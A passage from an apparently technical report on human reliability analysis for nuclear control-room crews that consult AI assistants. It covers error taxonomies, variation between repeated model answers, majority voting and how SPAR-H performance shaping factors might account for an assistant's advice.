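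Suppose a crew consults an assistant 1,000 times. The assistant recommends the wrong action 50 times, and the crew follows 15 of those recommendations. Six of those 15 rested on a fabrication that the crew believed. Another 30 answers recommend the right action but include a fabricated detail, which the crew misses in 20 cases. The crew has then followed a wrong recommendation 15 times and missed a fabrication 26 times. An analyst who added these counts would report 41 failures, but the crew took only 15 wrong actions. The total counts six of those actions twice and includes 20 missed fabrications that did not lead to a wrong action.

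Some of those 20 could still do damage later. Suppose the assistant correctly tells the crew to isolate generator B but falsely adds that the steam line to the turbine-driven pump is already shut. The crew follows the recommendation and leaves the line open. In the four-branch tree this counts as a success, so the third event covers something that the first does not.

Believing a fabrication still fits better one level down, as a cause of a human failure event. In the risk model, the crew must close the steam line, so the human failure event is that the crew leaves it open. Believing a fabrication is one way that can happen, which makes it a cognitive failure mode in IDHEAS-ECA's terms. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of following wrong advice. If the analyst records all of these as causes of a defined event, nothing is counted twice in the total.

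A crew can also err by rejecting a correct answer after noticing a fabricated detail in it, which is Hildebrandt's second event. The tree counts overriding wrong advice as a success, although the crew's own plan may be wrong too.

Hildebrandt's page *IDHEAS-ECA* places automation bias under decision-making and describes the assistant as a team member under a function it calls teamwork. Placing automation bias under decision-making is too narrow, because accepting a false diagnosis is a failure of understanding, and the choice of function changes the estimate. Describing the assistant as a team member conflicts with the NRC's definition of interteam coordination, which covers only teams of people.

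In *HRA Methods Compared for AI-Assisted Operations*, Hildebrandt recommends using ATHEANA to find scenarios in which the advice makes a wrong action look right, then IDHEAS-ECA to explain how the failure happens, and finally SPAR-H to estimate its probability. The analyst will search more thoroughly with ATHEANA if they already have a list of what the assistant could get wrong at each step.

### SHERPA with a non-human agent

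SHERPA (Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Analysis), which Embrey published in 1986, is a way to build such a list. The analyst breaks a job into steps and records the credible errors at each step, their consequences and any later step where someone could catch the errors.

In Human Reliability's *AI Agents and Human Performance*, Dominic Furniss of the consultancy Human Reliability Associates extends this to jobs that people share with AI. He first asks the analyst to find out how people really do the work. In an intensive care unit he studied, nurses sometimes gave urgent medication without a prescription when no doctor was available, against hospital rules. An AI system designed around the rules could have blocked them. The analyst then writes one list of steps for people and machines together. For a tube rupture it might look like this:

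1. The crew notices the alarms and levels.
2. An operator types a question.
3. Software fetches pages from the procedures.
4. The model writes an answer.
5. The supervisor compares the answer with the panel.
6. An operator closes the valves.
7. The crew watches the level.

If the model identifies the wrong generator at step 4, the crew can catch the mistake at step 5 or step 7, but by step 7 the crew will already have isolated a healthy generator.

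Furniss groups the possible failures under the AI itself, its interaction with people, and the design of the whole system. The groups cover a lot, but they mix causes, such as biased training data, with effects, such as a miscalculated value. An analyst can use only the effects to predict what the operator might do. Furniss also lists as a hallucination a case in which an AI searched incident records for patterns and returned hundreds of "glass-related" reports that merely mentioned equipment with glass parts. The reports were real but misclassified. A reader could discover that error by opening one of them, which would be impossible with a fabricated report.

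The proposal appears in a blog post from a company that sells this kind of analysis. Furniss drafted the post with Claude's help, and it includes no test of the extended method. The joint list of steps is still useful, because an analyst has to write down where each of the assistant's errors could be detected.

### The tube rupture, error by error

The table below does this for six errors. Suppose the crew has 30 minutes from the rupture to finish isolating generator B, and the job takes 5, so it must start by minute 25. The crew reads the assistant's answer at minute 10, except in the last row. The final column gives the minutes from when the cue becomes available, or when the crew would probably look at it, to minute 25. All the times are invented, and an analyst would replace them with times from the plant's own calculations and simulator runs.

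| Assistant's error | Likely operator error | IDHEAS-ECA function | Cue that could reveal it | Time left to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented step: wait for a laboratory result before isolating | Omission: isolates too late | Decision-making | The written procedure has no such step | 15 minutes if the crew looks at once |
| Wrong generator: A instead of B | Commission: isolates A | Understanding | The level keeps rising in B | 15 minutes before the valves close, about 7 if the crew notices at minute 18 |
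| Left-out content: the steam line to the turbine-driven pump | Omission: leaves the line open | Decision-making | Pressure in B keeps falling after isolation | About 5 minutes, if the crew notices at minute 20 |
| Stale plant state: the level in B from before it rose | Omission: does not isolate | Detection | The time of the reading, or the live display | 15 minutes if the answer shows the time, about 5 if the crew next checks the panel at minute 20 |
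| Wrong unit: a relief valve setting of 1,000 kPa instead of 1,000 psi | Commission: sets the valve to open at about a seventh of the right pressure | Action execution | The figure is far outside the valve's usual range | 15 minutes before the operator enters it, none afterwards |
| Correct advice that arrives at minute 24 | Omission: isolates too late | None (it adds to P<sub>t</sub>, the probability of acting too late) | The clock | 1 minute |

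If the assistant gives the wrong unit, the crew has no time to correct the error after acting on it, because radioactive steam escapes as soon as the relief valve opens. If the assistant leaves out a steam line, the cue that could reveal the error appears only after the crew thinks it has finished isolating the generator, when nobody may be looking for one.

Some of the errors are revealed by the same cue. A crew that doesn't look at the live level in generator B will miss both the wrong generator and the stale reading, so an analyst shouldn't treat the chances of catching them as independent. The cue must also come from somewhere other than the assistant, which may repeat the old reading when the crew asks it to confirm the level.

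People make some of these mistakes without an assistant. In *Quantifying Interface Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms* (2026), participants made 22 errors in 518 tasks, most often by confusing systems with similar names. They also miscopied long values and made mistakes converting between megapascals and kilopascals. One participant caught a mix-up of systems on a second check, while another, under a heavy mental load, did not. An operator who might confuse two names unaided may not reliably notice when an assistant has confused them. However, the experiment did not test advice, so it does not show how likely operators are to notice an assistant's error.

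Filling in the function column also takes judgement. The operator who enters 1,000 kPa does what the answer recommended, so an analyst could argue that the failure was in decision-making, when the crew accepted the value.

### Which distinctions raters agree on

An error rate for each row is of little use if two people would file the same answer under different rows. Researchers usually measure agreement between raters with Cohen's kappa:

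$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the share of cases on which two raters agree and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters when errors are rare. Badave and colleagues compared a human reviewer's labels with those of a language model acting as judge. On referential errors the two agreed in 203 of 224 runs, or 91%, but both labelled so few runs as faulty that they would agree on 89% by chance, so kappa is only 0.18.

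Raters agree most when they can compare an answer with the correct one. In *Halluscoring 2026*, two annotators compared the answers of 17 models with verified answers, and kappa for whether an answer was a hallucination ranged from 0.94 to 0.98. In *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), trained annotators compared texts containing deliberate errors with the originals, and kappa for the type of error was lower, from 0.74 in Hindi to 0.83 in English. A wrong generator or a wrong unit should be about as easy to classify if raters have the plant's true state and its procedures.

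In the logs that Badave and colleagues studied, agreement between the two raters, one of which was a model, had a kappa of about 0.6 for factual, procedural and scope errors, and about 0.2 for logical and referential ones. The low figures may be due more to the model's poor judgment than to unclear categories. They don't seem to be explained by differences between the paper's definitions and those given to the model, since the definitions of scope errors differed at least as much as the others and agreement on those was among the best. A plant probably shouldn't leave the labelling to models yet. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three models labelled the same medical answers with identical instructions, and their average kappa was 0.118.

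An answer's potential for harm is harder to rate than its factual accuracy. In *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles*, clinicians who reviewed answers about bone stress injuries agreed least on whether an answer could do harm, and agreed less on whether it was comprehensive than on most other qualities. Asgari's severity classes and omission counts depend on these same judgements, and Asgari's article gives no figure for how often the first two doctors agreed.

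An HRA analyst can leave raters with much less to judge. The risk assessment already estimates what follows if a crew isolates the wrong generator, so raters only have to record which generator the answer named. To catch omissions, engineers could list in advance what a complete answer to each question must contain, and raters would tick off the items. The list will cover only the questions the engineers thought of. Software can detect stale readings and late answers from the times in its log.

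## What does variation between answers do to a human error estimate?

Even after an analyst has sorted an assistant's errors by type, the rate for each type is an average over many questions and runs. For example, two hypothetical assistants are each right 90% of the time. The erratic assistant gets a random tenth of its answers wrong, whatever the question. The steady assistant always gives the same answer to a given question, so it is wrong on the same tenth of questions every time. Neither assistant is updated, because an update can change answers for reasons other than chance.

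Suppose software asks the same question three times and passes on the majority answer. The erratic assistant then misleads the crew only if at least two of the three runs are wrong:

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

Taking the majority answer from three runs cuts the varying assistant's error from 10% to 2.8%. The error may be slightly lower, because two wrong runs can name different wrong causes and produce no majority. The steady assistant's error stays at 10%, because asking again repeats the same mistake.

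### One ruptured tube

An HEP belongs to one event in one scenario, so the analyst needs the chance that the assistant is wrong about that scenario. Take the earlier crew and the rates borrowed from clinicians: 0.04 for misdiagnosing a tube rupture alone, 23% for ignoring good advice and 29% for losing a correct diagnosis to wrong advice. If *w* is the chance of a wrong answer to this crew's question, then:

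$$\text{HEP} = 0.04(1-w)(0.23) + 0.96\,w(0.29) + 0.04\,w$$

| Assistant | HEP with one answer | HEP with a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Erratic | 0.040 | 0.018 |
| Steady, if it gets this question right | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Steady, if it gets this question wrong | 0.318 | 0.318 |

An analyst who knows only that both assistants are 90% accurate would enter an HEP of 0.040 for each, which happens to equal the crew's HEP without an assistant. For the steady assistant, that figure is always either four times too high or eight times too low. If a tube ruptures once in 200 years, a rupture that the crew misdiagnoses would occur about once in 5,000 years at an HEP of 0.040 and once in 630 years at 0.318.

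Engineers can find out whether the steady assistant answers a question wrongly by asking it once, as long as the crew words the question the same way during the event. They learn almost nothing from a single trial of the erratic assistant. The steady assistant's chance of failing on the masked tube rupture is probably higher than one in ten, because its errors are likely to cluster in scenarios where the obvious diagnosis is wrong.

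An operator who doubts the answer may also ask again. The erratic assistant's second answer is independent of its first and has a one in ten chance of being wrong. If the steady assistant's first answer was wrong, its second will be wrong too, which is complete dependence in SPAR-H's terms.

### Why the same question gets different answers

The first cause of variation is the random draw that picks each piece of text. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes it as a weighted choice controlled by a setting called temperature. The software raises each probability to the power of one over the temperature, then rescales them to add up to 1. If a model gives 60% to "A" and 40% to "B" as the name of the leaking generator, a temperature of 1 keeps those odds, 0.5 makes them 69% to 31%, and zero always picks "A". *A pragmatic workflow for integrating large language models into toxicological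 risk assessment* notes that one such choice can steer the words after it towards a materially different answer.

A language model can answer the same request differently even at temperature zero, a setting that should make every run identical. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes asking an open model to tell the user about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens (words or parts of words). Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and more differences followed.

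This happens because computers round numbers, so the order of an addition can change its result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10<sup>20</sup>) − 10<sup>20</sup> comes to 0, while 0.1 + (10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup>) comes to 0.1. A server groups requests that arrive together into a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. One user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server.

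Rounding can change which word a model picks when two are nearly tied. In one example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), a model gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one set-up, but "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% on another. The tests used small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy on competition mathematics varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, which fell to zero when the computer kept more digits. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that rounding noise is negligible for words with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. The noise therefore mostly changes answers that already had middling probabilities.

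Yuan and colleagues attribute some of the variation to the unpredictable timing of parallel computations. Thinking Machines Lab disagrees. It found that an identical batch of requests always gives an identical result, and argues that the variation users notice comes from changes in the load on the server. If that is right, a plant that tests an assistant on its own quiet server could see repeatable answers, then get different ones in an emergency, when several people ask at once.

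The third cause is the operator, who will rarely type the same sentence twice.

### How often the substance changes

Published rates of agreement between repeated runs depend heavily on the task. The review *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* cites one study in which only 32% of ChatGPT's answers about breast cancer patients were fully consistent, and another in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was consistent every time on head and neck cancers. In *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation*, a model sorted 408 items from knee-replacement cases three times, and any two runs agreed on 95.1% to 96.6% of them.

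A model's average score can stay steady while many of its answers change. In *Performance of large language models on the radiation and cancer biology practice exam*, GPT-3.5 scored between 60% and 62% on all five attempts at a 335-question exam, but it changed its answer to between 21% and 33% of the questions from one attempt to the next.

In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of asking a question again from the effect of rewording it. They asked eight models about a treatment and supplied the same summaries of clinical trials each time, so that document search could not cause a difference. Another model then judged whether each answer pointed to a higher, lower, unchanged or uncertain outcome. Two answers to an identical question received the same judgment 76.2% of the time. Agreement was 72.0% when one version asked whether the treatment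 works and the other whether it does not, so most of the disagreement came from asking twice rather than from rewording.

The gap grew to nearly eight points over four-turn conversations in which the simulated patient kept pushing one view. Some of the 24% disagreement on identical questions may come from the judging model or from harmless shifts between "unchanged" and "uncertain".

Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect of tone in *Sense and Sensitivity*. They rewrote patients' messages to sound more emotional or more hesitant, or changed or removed the patient's gender. Five models and a group of doctors then decided whether the patient could stay at home, needed a visit or needed a test. GPT-4o matched the doctors on the original messages (91.7% against 90.5%) but lost 10 points on the emotional versions. To rule out rewrites that had changed the medical facts,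 they kept only the cases in which the doctors' majority decision stayed the same. On those cases, GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points on average and two smaller models lost 13 to 14, while the doctors gained 0.8.

Each model's answer was the majority of three runs, so random sampling explains little of this variation. The models are older, and GPT-4o rather than patients wrote the rewrites. But operators also write differently under stress, and a test that uses calm, complete sentences will miss that effect.

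### When one run in three is dangerous

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability*, come closest to showing which real models resemble the two invented assistants. They took 54 difficult emergency cases from a Beijing hospital and put each one to six models three times, at least a day apart. Two emergency physicians scored all 972 answers without knowing which model had written them. They rated 44 answers (4.5%) as dangerous, meaning potentially fatal, contraindicated or grossly inadequate. The columns on repeated runs follow from Liu and colleagues' counts:

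| Model | Dangerous answers, of 162 | Cases dangerous in one run | In two runs | In all three | Cases with a dangerous majority, of 54 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 12 (7.4%) | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 11 (6.8%) | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 (5.6%) |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 11 (6.8%) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 (7.4%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 (3.1%) | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3 (1.9%) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2 (1.2%) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

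GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek V3.1 gave dangerous answers about equally often. GPT-5.1 gave its dangerous answers in 12 cases, in only one run of each, so a vote across runs would have removed all of them. DeepSeek V3.1 gave its dangerous answers in five cases, and a vote would have raised its rate slightly. Across all six models, voting would have cut the rate from 4.5% to 2.2%. If the errors had been independent, voting would have cut it to about 0.6%.

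These profiles are rough because each model gave so few dangerous answers. Liu and colleagues also attribute 75% of the variation in scores to differences between runs, but part of that 75% must come from the physicians, whose scores agreed only moderately. The dangerous ratings are more reliable, since both physicians independently gave 41 of the 44.

One case resembles the masked tube rupture. A 76-year-old man had weakness on one side and slurred speech, which suggested a stroke. His blood pressure also differed between his arms, because the real cause was a tear in the wall of the aorta. The usual stroke drugs can kill a patient with that condition. DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 Pro, the two models with the best average scores, each reasoned correctly in two runs and recommended such drugs in the third. At that rate, a doctor who asked either model once would have had a one-in-three chance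 of getting the dangerous answer.

### Idaho's three questions

There is less evidence for engineering tasks. In *Role of Uncertainty Quantification in the Explainability of Large Language Models for the Nuclear Industry*, Lybeck, Yadav and colleagues (2025) put three questions to Idaho National Laboratory's GPT-4o-based assistant. They worded each question three ways, as an ordinary user might to check whether the answers stay consistent.

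The answers about trash racks, the screens that keep debris out of a plant's cooling water, were all consistent. The answers about the stiffness of Inconel 690, a nickel alloy used in nuclear plants, were 211, 207 and 208 gigapascals. This 2% spread is harmless, but none of the answers included the fact that stiffness depends on temperature. The published value falls to 125.5 gigapascals at 2,000 °F. Most plant equipment never gets nearly that hot, but an engineer who judged the uncertainty by the spread would miss the larger source of error, which is temperature.

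The third question was how stress affects the time operators take to complete control-room actions. All three answers said that stress slows people down. Lybeck and colleagues, who include human reliability specialists, note that some kinds of acute stress speed people up and cause more errors. The assistant left this out all three times, so comparing the answers could not have revealed the omission.

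They also scored the answers' cosine similarity, which in its simplest form compares how often each word occurs in two texts. Two of the stiffness answers scored 95% because they were identical except for the number, the only part that mattered. A longer answer with nearly the same number scored about 63%. A plant that used this score to detect disagreement would miss a wrong generator letter and flag an extra sentence of advice.

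The researchers asked all three versions in one conversation and acknowledge that earlier answers may have influenced later ones. That makes agreement between the answers less informative than it would be across separate conversations. The paper illustrates a method for users and gives no error rates, so an analyst can't use it as a source of inputs for a human error probability.

### What a few simulator crews can show

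If an error occurs with probability *p* in each independent run, the chance of seeing none in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The largest *p* that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is the upper limit of a 95% bound:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Fourteen crews took part in the Halden study of tube ruptures. If 14 crews used an assistant and none failed, the rule would put the upper bound on their failure rate at 3/14, or 21%. The exact bound is 19%, because the rule slightly overstates it for small samples. Lowering the bound to 0.04, the value in the worked example, would take 75 crews with no failures, and lowering it to 0.01 would take 300.

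A study with no crew errors may also give no evidence about how crews respond to wrong advice. With the erratic assistant, there is a 23% chance (0.9<sup>14</sup>) that none of the 14 crews gets a wrong answer. With the steady assistant, either every crew gets one or none does. Researchers can test the response by planting a wrong answer for all 14 crews. If four follow it, the estimated probability of following it is 29%, with a wide interval of about 12% to 55%. Small groups are also good at exposing common failures. If one crew in five would fail, a group of 14 will include at least one failure 96% of the time.

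Engineers can test the assistant much faster, because it can answer the same question 300 times overnight. If all 300 answers are right, its error rate on that question, in that wording, is below about 1%. But the number of trials, *n*, should count only what varies independently. Three runs on each of 100 questions count as 300 trials of the erratic assistant but only 100 of the steady one, because the steady one repeats its answers. If every answer is right, the steady assistant's share of bad questions is below about 3%, and only for questions like those in the test. *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs* (2025) derives how to divide a fixed number of runs between questions and repeats when measuring how much a model disagrees with itself. Both numbers should grow with the square root of the total, so quadrupling the runs should double both.

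The two kinds of test can be combined. A simulator team could record the questions its 14 crews typed during a masked tube rupture, then put each one to the assistant a hundred times to estimate *w* from the crews' own wording.

### Fixed settings

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the parts of the software that depend on batch size, and all 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, this raised the time for 1,000 short answers from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building the approach into SGLang, a program for running language models.

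Fixing the random seed, the number from which software generates its random choices, does not guarantee identical answers. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a fixed seed repeats the random draws but does not remove the numerical effects that can also change an answer. *A review for navigating the trade-offs* reports that commercial models with a seed option still gave differing answers, and recommends running a locked version of a model on one's own hardware.

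Full control of the settings makes the assistant give the same answer, right or wrong, every time it receives the same wording. This does not necessarily reduce the average error. It does mean that a test of a standard question predicts what crews will see, but if the tested answer is wrong, every crew that asks that question gets the wrong answer. A crew that words the question its own way gets an untested answer, so fixed settings make most sense where the plant also fixes the wording of the questions.

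### Repeated queries and visible disagreement

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that majority voting typically gains 10 to 20 percentage points on reasoning tasks. But voting amplifies whichever answer is more common. If each run is wrong 60% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 65% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting hurt small models on most of the hard science problems it covers. Most runs may well be wrong on the masked tube rupture.

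Software could instead show the crew that the runs disagree. For 35 of the 44 dangerous answers in Liu and colleagues' data, the same model also gave at least one safe answer to the same case. For 58 of the 928 safe answers, it also gave at least one dangerous answer. Used as an alarm, disagreement would have a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 6%. Its d′ would be about 2.4, compared with 0.5 for hedging words and 1.1 for missing citations.

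A real display would do worse, because the physicians already knew the correct diagnosis when they judged safety. A crew would see three texts that differ in many harmless ways and spend time working out which differences matter. Liu and colleagues didn't have clinicians use the answers, and Lybeck and colleagues didn't test whether users who compare answers make better decisions.

The remaining nine dangerous answers came from cases in which all three runs were dangerous, and there a display would add false reassurance. Better models may not remove such errors. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) cites work by Tan and colleagues, who found that consistently repeated errors do not become rarer as models grow, and that all four families of detection methods they tried performed poorly on them. In the medical case study in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*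 (2026), models that applied a concept more consistently were more vulnerable to mistakes that clinicians had confirmed, even after the researchers controlled for benchmark scores.

Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.1 gave dangerous answers in all three runs on the patient with the torn aorta. Their answers mentioned the unequal blood pressures but attributed them to other causes, such as a narrowed artery in one arm. A doctor who asked either model three times would have received three matching answers that seemed to account for the one sign that pointed to the tear.

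## Which performance shaping factors have been proposed for assistants' advice?

The last few sections used a tree whose branches show whether the assistant's answer is right and whether the crew follows it. An analyst who works with SPAR-H would more likely treat the assistant as one of the conditions the crew works under, and extend an existing performance shaping factor (PSF) to cover it or add a new one.

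### Old factors and new ones

Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024), in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*, considered which existing factors might apply. The most obvious is SPAR-H's factor for ergonomics and the human-machine interface, whose definition already includes the adequacy of software. An analyst could also use the complexity factor, or the training factor if the concern is that operators don't know the system well enough. Petro-HRA, a method for the petroleum industry, has a teamwork factor that would fit if analysts came to see the assistant as more like a person than a program, though in 2024 that still seemed like science fiction to Skogstad and colleagues.

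They would prefer new factors and new task types, because the numbers for the old ones describe people using other tools. They also doubt that analysts can predict how a system with billions of parameters will affect the people around it, and they point out that any analysis goes out of date if the system keeps learning. A plant can keep its analysis current by locking the version of its assistant and repeating the analysis at each update.

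Bye argues that a method centered on the human can still describe what the human does, whatever the technology, and that AI may not add any failure modes to those of earlier automation. He is probably right about most failure modes, since operators accepted false indications long before language models existed. But a method that covers a failure mode may still lack the numbers to quantify it.

### What the choice does to the tube rupture

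The worked example in the first section gave the crew an HEP of 0.04 for the diagnosis, with the interface rated as ordinary. SPAR-H's other levels for the interface are good (multiplier 0.5), poor (10) and missing or misleading (50). If the analyst puts the assistant under this factor, the HEP becomes:

- 0.01 × 2 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.02 if the assistant counts as good;
- 0.4 / 1.39 = 0.29 if it counts as poor, with the correction for three adverse factors;
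- 2.0 / 2.99 = 0.67 if it counts as misleading, with the same correction.

The highest figure is 33 times the lowest. The official guidance, *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011), helps a little with the choice. It uses "misleading" for inaccurate instruments and "poor" for problems such as bad labels and clumsy software. By analogy, an assistant that names the wrong generator is "misleading", and one that is merely awkward to use is "poor".

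But the same wrong answer could also go under procedures. Whaley and colleagues treat job aids as a special case of ergonomics, and prefer the procedures factor when the deficiency concerns a procedure. An assistant that recites the steps for isolating a generator could fall on either side of that line. The table gives the diagnosis HEP for a bad assistant under each factor that might hold it:

| Factor | Level | Multiplier | HEP |
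|---|---|---|---|
| Work processes (includes coordination and communication) | Poor | 2 | 0.07 |
| Complexity | High instead of moderate | 5 instead of 2 | 0.10 |
| Procedures | Available, but poor | 5 | 0.17 |
| Experience and training | Low | 10 | 0.29 |
| Interface | Poor | 10 | 0.29 |
| Procedures | Incomplete | 20 | 0.45 |
| Interface | Missing or misleading | 50 | 0.67 |

Under the procedures factor, wrong content counts as "available, but poor" and missing content as "incomplete", so an assistant that leaves out a step gets a worse rating than one that invents a step. Under the interface factor, both errors could count as "missing or misleading". The method gives the analyst no basis for choosing between these ratings, because its multipliers are meant for paper procedures and control panels.

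In the masked tube rupture, the interface factor is already at its worst level without an assistant. The radiation indications have failed, and the guidance rates failed instruments as "missing or misleading", so the human error probability is already 0.67. SPAR-H allows only one level per factor, so an assistant that repeats the misleading information cannot worsen the rating, and the analysis would show no harm from it.

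A single rating also has to cover an assistant that is good on most days and misleading on some. If the assistant is right 95% of the time, the weighted HEP is 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.67 = 0.052, which is worse than the crew's 0.04 without it. With these multipliers, an assistant lowers the HEP only if it is wrong less than about 3% of the time. With the clinicians' rates used earlier, the break-even point is about 10%. Those rates imply a multiplier of 0.23 when the answer is right and about 12 when it is wrong, so SPAR-H's "good" understates the benefit of right answers and its "misleading" overstates the harm of wrong ones, if clinicians are any guide to control-room crews.

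### Hildebrandt's factors and the trust factors

Hildebrandt has made the most specific proposal for new factors. His wiki page *Performance Shaping Factors* lists four:

- AI system reliability is the probability that the advice is correct for the type of task in hand.
- Trust calibration is how well the operator's trust matches that reliability.
- Communication quality is how clear and specific the assistant's output is.
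- Recommendation specificity is whether the assistant proposes a definite action or makes a general observation. Hildebrandt expects a specific recommendation to be more dangerous when it is wrong.

The summary of *Report 5* lists "recommendation correctness" as the fourth factor. It is hard to distinguish from reliability, and neither is much like the existing factors. Stress and training are conditions that the crew works under throughout an event, while the correctness of an answer is an outcome that varies from one question to the next. *Report 5* also proposes adding a branch to event trees for whether the advice is correct. An analyst who puts a 5% error rate on that branch and then raises the HEP because the assistant is unreliable counts the same errors twice. Reliability works better on the branch, which leaves the PSFs to describe how the crew responds.

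Hildebrandt calls all the values now in use illustrative because data are lacking. In his sensitivity analysis, which varies the inputs to see which affect the result most, AI reliability and automation bias contributed most of the uncertainty. That ranking depends on the range he allowed for each input, and he had to choose those ranges without data too.

He also identifies a problem that no multiplier can fix. On the page *SPAR-H*, he notes that the method adjusts an action's HEP for one earlier event, the success or failure of the previous action. With an assistant, the outcome depends on whether the crew had the right idea, whether the advice was right, and how the crew used it. SPAR-H's dependency formulas raise the HEP only after an earlier failure, so they do not cover the failure the assistant adds, in which a crew has the right diagnosis and then loses it.

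Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025) took a psychological approach in *Trustworthiness and Trust*. The team, from Idaho National Laboratory and Old Dominion University, reviewed 41 human-factors papers and grouped them by what drives trust in an AI system at a nuclear plant: the system's trustworthiness (21 papers), its performance (9), the operator's skill (5) and perceived risk (6).

The review gives no HEP multiplier for any of these factors. It borrows a formula in which trust depends on the user's general readiness to trust and the system's perceived trustworthiness, but it doesn't specify the function. Even with a complete formula, the analyst would still have to work out how trust affects error, because more trust lowers the HEP when the answer is right and raises it when the answer is wrong. Perceived risk is also hard to quantify. People relied on automation more when the stakes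 were high in some of the experiments that Yamani and colleagues cite, and less in others, so an analyst wouldn't know whether to set the multiplier above or below 1. The same team is running experiments on colour-coded confidence displays with university students and laboratory employees, which may produce more usable performance data.

### What would set the multipliers

To calculate a multiplier, an analyst needs to know how often people fail at the same tasks with and without a certain condition, because the multiplier is the ratio of the two rates. The NRC's draft report *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data*, by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, is an example of a proper basis. It sorts published error rates from plants, simulators, other industries and laboratory experiments into 27 tables. Twenty tables cover the performance-influencing factors of IDHEAS-ECA,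 one each, including interfaces, system transparency and training. None is devoted to advice from an AI system.

SPAR-H's own multipliers are less well sourced. The 2005 report didn't make their origin clear, and Boring and Blackman later wrote a separate paper to document it. So a new factor need not meet a higher standard than the existing ones, but it should be based on a measured ratio.

Experiments in the earlier sections allow rough ratios for a few candidates. They come in pairs, because a feature that makes people accept an answer helps when the answer is right and harms when it is wrong. The ratio of failure rates is also misleading when most people fail anyway, because a rate can't rise past 100%. The ratio of the odds has no such ceiling, and SPAR-H's correction formula multiplies odds, so the table gives the odds ratio in brackets:

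| Candidate factor | When the answer is wrong | When the answer is right | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of checking: a diagram instead of plain text | 0.54 (0.47) | No figure | 125 adults checking school maths |
| Apparent citation support: at least one passage seemed to support the answer | 8 (22) | 0.35 (0.16) | 46 doctors |
| Agreement with the operator's hypothesis | No figure | No figure | – |
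| Expressed confidence: a hedge wherever the model reported high uncertainty | 0.88 (0.75) | 1.9 (2.5) | 210 people judging puzzle moves |
| AI training | No figure | No figure | – |

Ease of checking has the clearest evidence, because Zhou and colleagues controlled which participants saw the diagram. But most of their worked solutions contained an error, and no participant had to diagnose a plant fault under time pressure. To set a multiplier for crews, a simulator team would need to give them the same wrong advice in one form that is easy to check and another that is laborious to check, and record how long checking takes.

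The figure of 8 for citation support is the largest in the table and among the least well supported. It rests on 48 decisions, and a standard 95% interval runs from about 2 to 32. It also depends on the doctors' own judgement of the passages. An analyst who rates a plant in advance can know whether the assistant will supply a passage, but not how it will look to a crew. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the presence of sources reduced acceptance of wrong answers, with a ratio of 0.87. The multiplier is therefore below 1 if the factor is "the assistant cites sources" and above 1 if it is "the sources look convincing". The experiment that Chanda and colleagues propose would give the multiplier for convincing sources a sound basis.

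There is no usable figure for the effect of an assistant agreeing with the operator's hypothesis. The closest evidence is Batista and Griffiths's number game. The rate of failure to find the rule was only 1.3 times as high with the default chatbot as with random sequences, but the odds of failure were 6.7 times as high. Neither figure is suitable for a safety case. A test with crews would record each crew's diagnosis, randomly assign the assistant to agree, disagree or give no opinion, and count how many crews keep a wrong diagnosis.

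The table's ratio for expressed confidence suggests that hedging can do more harm than good. Using the acceptance rates from the puzzle study, if the assistant is wrong 5% of the time and every wrong reaction to its advice counts as a failure, hedging raises the failure rate from about 23% to 40%. Better-placed hedges would change this result, so the multiplier applies only to the model studied and would need to be measured again for others.

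The trial in Pakistan doesn't allow a comparison between doctors with and without AI training, because every doctor in it had the training. A trial that tested the effect would need to train half the crews and give both halves the same mix of right and wrong advice. Training could make crews more or less likely to accept the right advice, because the studies that Yamani and colleagues reviewed link competence with AI systems to greater trust in them.

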